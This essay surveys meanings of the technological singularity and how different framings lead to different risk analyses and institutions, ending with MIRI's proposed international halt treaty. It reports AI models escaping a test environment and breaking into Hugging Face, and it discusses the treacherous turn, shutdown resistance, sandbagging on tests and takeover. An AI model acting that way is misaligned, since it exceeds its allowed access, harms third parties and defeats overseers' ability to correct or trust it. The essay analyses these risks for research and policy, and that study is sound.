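# How framings of the technological singularity shape risk analysis and institutional design

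## What does "the singularity" mean, and what is a framing?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, usually caused by artificial intelligence (AI), after which change is too fast or too deep for human affairs to continue as before. The idea dates from the 1950s, but people have never quite agreed on what it means. To some, it means the arrival of a machine cleverer than any person; to others, a rate of technical progress or the point past which nobody can foresee anything. The disagreement matters because a government that expects one very clever machine will prepare for different dangers and build different institutions than one that expects an economic upheaval.

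### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) gave one sentence to a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. He did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. He also gave no date for the conversation and did not make clear which of the two men had chosen the word.

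In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument for an explosion also requires each redesign to yield enough improvement to drive the next one, and economists' growth equations depend on much the same condition.

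Good also had an economic reason to expect that machines would not stay at the human level for long. A critic had remarked on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the machine might secure humanity's survival or make humanity redundant.

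Writers today would call Good's machine a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. His proviso about docility has grown into the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Good had already come close to stating this problem in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion would lead to utopia or to extermination depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

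Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the term "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals, and existing models of the world would stop applying.

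Vinge objected to Ulam's sentence because he thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He thought a computer was only one possible form of that intellect, and listed computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as other routes to it. He called the first two intelligence amplification.

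In a conference talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) explained the choice of the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. He also distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose start and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which is over in perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, but compared a hard one to a natural disaster, possibly beyond any rational planning.

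Vinge placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the soft-takeoff authors. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came out the same year and brought the idea to a wide audience. He bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, and Sandberg sets out the steps in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next. Success attracts more resources, so the growth rate also rises. When one method reaches its limit, as the shrinking of transistors must, inventors move to another and growth continues. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and expected people to merge with their technology.

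### Nine meanings and three schools

Anders Sandberg, who wrote that survey at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. Four of them concern the course of growth:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster and takes the economy with it;
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
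- an inflexion point, the middle of an S-shaped curve, where acceleration gives way to slowing;
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible.

Two more meanings concern minds: Good's intelligence explosion, and the emergence of superintelligence by any route. The prediction horizon, which Sandberg credits to Vinge, concerns knowledge, since it marks the point where forecasting from present experience fails. The last two concern organisation. In a phase transition, the world shifts to a new kind of order, such as one where machines or altered humans succeed humanity. In a complexity disaster, increasingly dense connections raise both the rewards and the instability until a crisis comes.

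Some of these meanings are opposites. Anyone who equates the singularity with an inflexion point expects change to slow down afterwards, while a believer in the intelligence explosion expects it to speed up. Sandberg adds that the event might be local, with one small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy moving, and that it might unfold on the timescale of computers or of history. These differences matter for institutions because a local, fast singularity could be over before a legislature had met, whereas a global, slow one would resemble the industrial revolution, to which courts and parliaments had decades to respond. Sandberg reports that some critics would rather abandon the term, and that others dismiss the whole subject because real quantities do not become infinite, an objection that applies to only one of the nine meanings.

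Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he founded. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a bolder one.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technical change feeds on itself and keeps getting faster, but people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

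Vinge represents the event horizon view, named after the physicists' term for the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that human intelligence has produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on that intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a mind will do takes a mind at least as intelligent.

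Good and Yudkowsky represent the intelligence explosion view. Its core claim is that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

The three core claims support one another, so someone can consistently hold all of them. If technological advances lead to further advances, they may well come to improve intelligence. Because intelligence produces technology, this would create a feedback loop. A world shaped by new kinds of minds would very likely seem strange to those who came before it.

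The strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster claims to know what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim, and assumes that progress will keep its old pace when machines rather than human brains do the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, since "intelligence will surge to its physical limits" is a prediction of the kind the event-horizon claim rules out. The event-horizon claim looks weaker here, because a poor chess player who cannot guess the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, can still guess who will win.

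A planner who accepts one of the strong claims also accepts a view of what planning can achieve. If progress follows smooth curves, planners can set a timetable and have rules ready before each threshold. If the period after the singularity is totally unpredictable, they can't plan for it, so all their effort must come beforehand. If the singularity is a chain reaction, there may be a period afterward worth planning for but no time to correct mistakes before it begins. Writers who blend the three schools into one singularity, which annoyed Yudkowsky, can end up recommending a timetable for an event they also call unforeseeable.

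Amnon Eden wrote *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policy makers, after several years of conferences and an edited volume. Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means that some quantity grows ever faster. Good chose intelligence, Kurzweil chose computations per second per dollar, and others chose economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, whether it lasts hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that an IQ score would be meaningless.

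This formula oversimplifies the literature. Ulam's sentence and several of Sandberg's nine meanings don't involve superintelligence, and a discontinuity that may take decades is hard to distinguish from fast continuous change. The formula is more useful for identifying where people disagree. Eden applies it to the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures evolution from galaxies to aircraft by the energy that flows through a given mass in a given time. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees the next step as no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

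Eden also insists on asking whose superintelligence is meant. The singularity is a possible threat to human existence if machines become superintelligent, but an escape from disease and ageing if people do so by amplifying their own minds. In Eden's account, the threat from machines comes from indifference. A system that pursues a goal without regard for people can do great harm without the malice shown in films, so alignment is a problem about goals rather than hostility.

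### The word in 2026

For most of its history, the term "singularity" referred to a future event, but in 2026 several prominent people in the technology industry began using it in the present tense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, collected their statements. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been arguing the same since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the singularity's "foothills". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential". An exponential curve has no special point on it, so his phrase implies Eden's acceleration without the discontinuity.

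These speakers and their reporters do not all mean the same event. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's definition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the singularity had begun. The text of his lecture, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), describes it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence was that AI had worked on longstanding mathematical problems, designed viruses and drugs, and run laboratory equipment. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) gave *Fortune*'s business readers a similar definition.

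The use of "the singularity" furthest from Good's idea comes from the payments company Stripe. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) broke the news of the company's letter to investors. Stripe dated the beginning to January 1, 2026. According to *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (Free Press Journal, 2026), it pointed to faster adoption of AI and a rise in the number of new firms, neither of which requires a superintelligence.

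The claim that the singularity has arrived can therefore be true under one definition and false under another. The acceleration of research directly supports the claim under Clark's definition. Good's definition requires AI that can build its successors with little human help. Axios reported in August that the industry had not fully reached that point, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Dramatic incidents do not settle the question either. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for material that would help them complete the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported one expert's view that the breach did not prove Altman's claim.

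### Framings

Sharper definitions would clear up part of this confusion, but people would still disagree about what deserves attention. Framings help describe that disagreement. A framing is a set of answers to four questions: what the analyst should study, which quantity to track, what would count as failure, and who has to act.

Good gave early answers to all four questions. He proposed studying the ultraintelligent machine and tracking its ability compared with that of people. The failure to avoid was conflict between several such "oracles", so Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one, and the duty to act fell to the United Nations, which would control it. Giving an institution worldwide authority over a single machine is a natural proposal for someone who sees the problem as a contest of intellects, but it would be unlikely to occur to someone worried about unemployment.

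Six framings now compete for the attention of researchers and governments.

| Framing | Object of study | Quantity to track | Failure | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative intelligence | The most capable machines, compared with people | The gap in ability, and how fast it widens | People can no longer control or correct the machines | AI developers, and states able to restrict them |
| Responsibility | The people and organisations behind each AI system | Who could foresee and control its actions | Harm for which nobody answers | Lawmakers, courts, and the firms that build or use AI |
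| Stewardship | The long-term future, including people not yet born | Which options remain open to later generations | A lasting loss that they cannot undo | Whoever holds a continuing duty of care |
| Services and society | Many AI systems and institutions working together | How they divide tasks, powers and checks | Breakdown or collusion among the parts | System designers and rule-making bodies |
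| Ordinary technology | The use of AI in workplaces and public services | The speed of adoption, and resilience to accidents and misuse | Harm that society cannot absorb, or benefits that never spread | Regulators of each sector, firms and users |
| Wealth and power | The distribution of income, influence and force | Who gains and who loses | A few people rule, or most people lose their say | Governments, voters and organised workers |

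The framing in each row leads to a different reading of the Hugging Face break-in, though people using any of them can accept the same account of what happened in July. An analyst of relative intelligence would ask whether the models had outwitted the people containing them, and whether the next models would do so more easily. A lawyer using the responsibility framing would ask who at OpenAI had approved the test and who owed Hugging Face compensation. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology would see a security failure that security engineers largely know how to remedy.

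A framing is also different from a forecast. Suppose two officials both expect that by 2029 AI systems will do nearly all AI research on their own. One studies the systems and tracks how far their abilities exceed those of the staff who check them. This official fears that the staff will become unable to correct an error, and wants the government to license the few laboratories that build the systems. The other studies the companies' owners, tracks their share of national income, fears that they will stop needing anyone else's labour or consent, and wants the tax and competition authorities to act first. A better forecast would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on what the systems will do and when.

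People can also share a framing and differ over dates. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge, who quoted that forecast, gave a range of dates starting in 2005. The century ended without such a machine, but this did not affect Good's argument about machines designing machines.

The separation is not perfect. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology are committed to the view that adoption takes time, whatever laboratories produce. Evidence about timing can therefore count against their framing, but not against one that asks who is responsible for harm. If AI transformed most of the economy within a year, they would have to give up their framing.

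## Why does it matter how much smarter than people machines become?

Writers who adopt the relative-intelligence framing often explain why the gap in ability matters by comparing people with other animals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell notes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future people allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014).

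Joined to Good's intelligence explosion, their argument has four premises:

1. People dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than people.
3. Such machines can improve themselves or design better successors, so the gap can grow large.
4. When a far more capable agent and a less capable one have conflicting goals, the more capable agent gets its way.

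If all four are true, people will keep control of their future only if the machines share their goals or nobody builds the machines.

### Can machines pull ahead?

The first premise is roughly right, since gorillas are far stronger than people and their strength has not helped them. But individual cleverness explains only part of human success. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861. Aboriginal people lived in the same area, but the explorers did not know how to prepare its plants safely. Henrich concludes that people owe their dominance mostly to knowledge that groups build up over generations. His conclusion counts against the idea that one brilliant machine could work everything out alone. It is less reassuring about present AI systems, because developers train them on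 a large share of what people have written and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, defended the second and third premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He expected them to do so within centuries. To get beyond the human level, they would need what he called an extendible method, one that they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, whereas writing learning programs probably is. Chalmers thought that machines would take decades at most to go from the human level to above it, and decades at most after that to be at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

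All of this holds only "absent defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build more intelligent ones. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could do so. His argument is therefore more modest than it first looks, because he concludes only that superintelligence is on the way unless something intervenes, and governments can intervene.

Superintelligence may also be possible without any single machine being cleverer than a person. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report by a Google DeepMind team that included the company's co-founder Shane Legg, describes one such route. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article about the report, if a thousand copies of a human-level system are running today and the number grows tenfold each year, there will be a hundred million after five years. The team regards a hundred million copies that share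 their knowledge and think a hundred times faster than people as a superintelligence in its own right. The tenfold growth is an assumption about the supply of computing power, and the report also discusses six obstacles.

### A growth equation

How large the gap becomes depends mainly on the third premise. Chalmers assumed that any rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Sandberg examines a simple equation, taken from the economics of growth, that shows how much hangs on an assumption of this kind:

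X' = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge or ability, and X' is how fast it grows. The constant g sets the starting pace. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing ability helps produce more. Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.1 a year, so growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of φ.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
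| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With φ at 0.5, the solution is X = (1 + 0.05t)², where t is the number of years. Ability keeps growing, but the first doubling takes about eight years and the second nearly twelve. With φ at 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about seven years. With φ at 1.5, X = 1/(1 − 0.05t)². The first doubling takes just under six years, the second about four and the third about three. Each doubling takes roughly 70% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 20 years before the formula divides by zero.

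Nothing real becomes infinite at that moment. A formula that gives an infinite answer has left out something that would start to matter first, such as a shortage of energy or of useful facts still to discover. According to earlier work quoted by Sandberg, singularities in such equations "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population is an example. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people produce more inventions, and more inventions feed more people. The resulting equation has the same form with φ equal to 2, so it also diverges at a finite date. Population growth followed that kind of curve for a long time but left it in the 1970s, and one explanation is that parents began to invest more in fewer children.

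Sandberg found that economists usually choose equations that rule out explosive growth, because they consider infinite knowledge in a finite time impossible. He thinks this standard is too strict, since an equation can describe the next few decades well even if it must eventually fail.

The table also shows that an explosion would be hard to notice early. After five years the three columns are so close that nobody could tell them apart using measurements of ability with an ordinary margin of error. The date of the explosion is also very sensitive to φ. With the same starting pace, the formula diverges after 100 years if φ is 1.1 and after 10 years if φ is 2.

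The wider argument does not strictly require an explosion. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and eventually overtakes it. People might still be surprised, because they are much better at noticing differences near their own level than differences far below it. Without feedback, though, the gap widens slowly enough for them to respond, so the time available depends on the third premise.

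### Three feedback loops

Building AI involves very different kinds of work, which a single X does not distinguish. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the work into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and prepares better data, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes on the work of companies such as Nvidia and designs better chips, which run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips.

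The three researchers, who wrote the report for the research organisation Forethought, expect automation to reach the software loop first, then chip design, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. Chip designers pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so there is less for an AI to learn from. Chip production involves physical work throughout the supply chain, and robotics has progressed slowly. Earlier loops would probably keep running when later ones start, so three kinds of explosion are possible.

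| Type of explosion | Loops at work | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print enough chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

Each percentage is the probability that, once AI does all the work in a loop, doubling the amount of work would more than double the output. If it did, the next doubling would come sooner than the last, and progress would accelerate. This threshold is the same as φ = 1. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If X stands for the research effort built up so far, those figures are values of φ. At the starting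 pace used above, 1.2 would put the divergence 50 years away and 3.6 less than four years away, while at 0.4 it would never come. The estimate therefore leaves nearly everything open, and 50% is a fair summary of that uncertainty.

The evidence for hardware is somewhat better. Each doubling of the effort spent on chip research has produced roughly five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. The loops can also be enough together even if each is too weak alone. Sandberg's survey had already found this possibility in economists' models of capital and innovation. However, all the percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. An explosion is also possible without acceleration if AI researchers are much faster than the people they replace.

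Davidson and colleagues estimate that in an intelligence explosion, better software could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about 10^13 before reaching physical limits. Better chips might multiply it by another 10^6, and more factories by another 10^5. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective computing power has brought an improvement about as large as the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship lasted, software alone would bring about four more improvements of that size.

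The type of explosion matters to anyone who wants to regulate it. A software explosion would most likely happen first in the United States, inside a few companies, and would leave the fewest outward signs. A full-stack explosion would need mines, robots and construction sites, which inspectors could see years in advance. Countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would probably take part.

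### What the laboratories report

By late 2026 the software loop was partly running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examined how much the company's coding agents speed up its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

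These are large gains for seven months, but they do not show whether φ is above or below 1, because two measurements give a rate of change and not whether that rate is rising. Spending on agents has also become substantial, and gains from buying more computing power are different from gains from cleverer AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

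The agents' performance was also very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such unevenness limits how much agents can speed up development overall. If agents did half of the work on a model instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the model would still take half as long as before, and no further improvement in the agents' half would shorten that. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI described people as "still central to AI development".

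Google DeepMind's two statements that autumn seem to contradict each other. In October, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. On November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

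The two statements are compatible if each is read narrowly, because AI can contribute a good deal to many parts of a project without yet shortening the whole by much. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs by itself. His evidence included a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. AI's contribution may also have grown between the two dates. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in a newspaper interview, so an outside measurement would be worth more than either statement.

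In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. At almost the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the dangers of faster progress. He asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### Would the more capable agent prevail?

A gap in ability is harmless if the more capable side has the same goals as the other. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect conflict. The first is his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make a machine kinder. The second is his instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Russell gives the example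 of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is "dead".

Even if these arguments are right about how a conflict could start, the smarter side might not win it. The cleverest people seldom hold the most power, and money, numbers and weapons settle many disputes. An AI system would also start out weak, because it would run on computers that people own and can unplug. Those who expect smarter machines to win reply that differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the difference between people and gorillas. They can add that companies keep giving AI systems more access to code and networks, and that in July OpenAI's models used such access to break into Hugging Face.

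Another weakness of the gorilla comparison is that gorillas had no say in what humans would want, whereas developers train their systems and can test them before release. Russell agrees that people have this advantage, and much of his book is about how to use it. The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for a very large gap in intelligence, which nobody has yet observed, and much less convincing for the modest gap that would probably come first.

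Takeover is the most dramatic risk that follows from the premise. Bostrom feared that one system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Deception would probably come earlier. A system that people can still correct has a reason to behave well until they no longer can, and Bostrom called the moment its behaviour changes the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of safety as systems get better at recognising tests. People can also lose control without the machine planning it, when its work becomes too fast or too difficult for them to check.

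AI companies now look for some of these dangers. The Gemini report has a long chapter on loss of control, and its assessment of chemical and biological risks includes a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Proposals to prevent machines from becoming smarter than people, by treaty or by limits on computing power, are also based on these risks.

### Instructing a willing machine

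Most of these worries would disappear if a superintelligence sincerely wanted to do as people asked. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that one serious problem would remain. A machine far smarter than people would have options that they could not have imagined, and human concepts might fit those options badly. Nobody can give a direct example, because a person would have to imagine such an option to describe it. Conitzer therefore asks, by analogy, what it would mean for humans to serve ants faithfully, by the ants' own concepts.

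He answers with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who work for ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, which are tasks an ant could value, but they never develop science and are helpless when a disease arrives. In the second, the humans are free to plan for themselves and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

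The next three memoirs add restrictions to prevent such disasters, but each restriction also limits how humans can help the ants. In one, humans may study the world but must act as they did before, so they identify the deadly fungus but can only watch the colonies collapse. In another, humans may only give information, so they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In the third, humans may take only actions that an ant would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug.

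In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ant hill as sacred and are willing to change everything else. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect one species on one planet, though the ants do not know what a planet is. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to accelerate some of them to nearly the speed of light. The council's question resembles a well-known approach to alignment, favoured by Russell, in which an AI is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

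In the memoirs, helpers that stay within the ants' concepts cannot provide most of the help that makes them valuable, but once they go beyond those concepts, the ants no longer direct them in any meaningful sense.

People, unlike ants, have language, which narrows the problem because they can tell a machine what outcome they want and leave the methods to it. A patient who knows nothing about antifungal drugs can still ask to be cured and judge the result. But the humans in the second memoir also had an outcome to pursue, and they used the anteater farms to pursue it.

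Another reply is that human understanding may have no upper limit, so a machine could eventually explain anything to people. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that intelligence stops just above the human level, but he sees no basis for confidence in it. People still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. He concedes that some of the memoirs may describe acceptable futures. Many people would settle for a world in which a powerful guardian prevents disasters and otherwise leaves them alone, even if they missed possibilities they could never have understood.

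### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Calling machines "smarter than people" assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly rejected this assumption in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that intelligence consists of many different abilities and that a mind can be strong in some and weak in others. OpenAI's figures support his view for present systems, since the same agents that do well at monitoring fail at three-quarters of another kind of coding task.

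However, the danger does not depend on a single scale. Gorillas are stronger than people, but strength does not decide conflicts between the two species. The fourth premise requires only that a machine be better than people at the abilities that decide a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and finding weaknesses in software. Conitzer thinks that even a few such advantages could be disastrous. For example, a system might design and release a deadly organism even if it could not invent a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year.

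Chalmers had a similar answer for the third premise. He considers an ability, G, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more G. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, G will explode, whether or not it counts as intelligence, and so will any other ability that rises with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for G, which is one reason the laboratories' figures attract so much attention.

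These replies save the argument, but they change what analysts should measure. If the danger comes from particular abilities, a single overall score can hide a dangerous ability in a system that is mediocre on average, or a weakness that could let people keep control of a system that scores very well. The growth equation is then only a rough guide, because it has a single X. A regulator would need to measure ability in AI research, biology, hacking and persuasion separately, and work out how these abilities combine.

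### What the framing leaves out

Many harms from AI don't depend on how intelligent the system is. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) surveys nine debates, including one on the singularity and others on privacy, manipulation, bias and opacity. An AI system might refuse someone a credit card or advise a court to deny bail, and neither the person affected nor an expert may be able to find out how it reached that result. A fairly crude program can do this, so an analyst who watches only the most capable machines would miss it. Müller also thinks people who work on ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threat from a new technology and underestimate how much existing law, such as product liability, can cover.

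Relative intelligence is also a poor guide to how people will use AI against one another. The framing compares machines with humanity as if humanity had one set of goals. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would not create the kind of conflict the fourth premise describes, even if the owner used it to rule everyone else.

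## Which institutions follow from a gap in intelligence?

Most safety law works by trial and correction. A manufacturer sells a car with weak brakes, people get hurt, courts award damages, and the next model has better brakes. This works only if somebody can still make the correction, and nobody can if a far more capable agent wins every conflict. People who accept that premise therefore want institutions that act before a dangerous system exists, or at least before anyone releases it. They have proposed an international halt, legal duties that depend on the amount of computing used in training, tests that trigger safeguards, and threats of sabotage between states.

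### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's nonprofit, has argued for a halt. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with methods like today's. Bensinger expects little warning and points to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

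Bensinger and colleagues want governments to start by building an "off switch", the practical ability to shut down advanced AI projects. Governments would identify who runs such projects, track the hardware, confine the work to a few monitored sites and decide in advance who gives the order to shut down. Bensinger and colleagues hope the off switch will also appeal to people who reject a full ban, because it would help in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic.

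MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty that would follow from a gap in intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. People could keep using existing models.

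Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, so intelligence agencies and police would locate the chips that already exist. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Developers could use better algorithms to get around a limit on chips, so the treaty would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls, then sanctions, and finally members could use any other means they chose to disrupt a dangerous project.

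The halt would have to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign a treaty. Even with one, leaders might hear rumours of a secret project and have to decide whether to trust the inspectors or abandon the halt.

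Some critics who also take the danger seriously think the case for a halt overlooks a stage when AI systems are about as good as people at research. In the comments on *The Problem*, one argued that this stage might last several years before far more capable systems exist. People could use that time to study misbehaviour in real systems, put the systems to work on alignment and show governments better evidence. A defender of the essay replied that nobody can predict with much confidence what such a period would be like. Recent progress by OpenAI's research agents suggests that the period may have begun, but doesn't show how long it will last.

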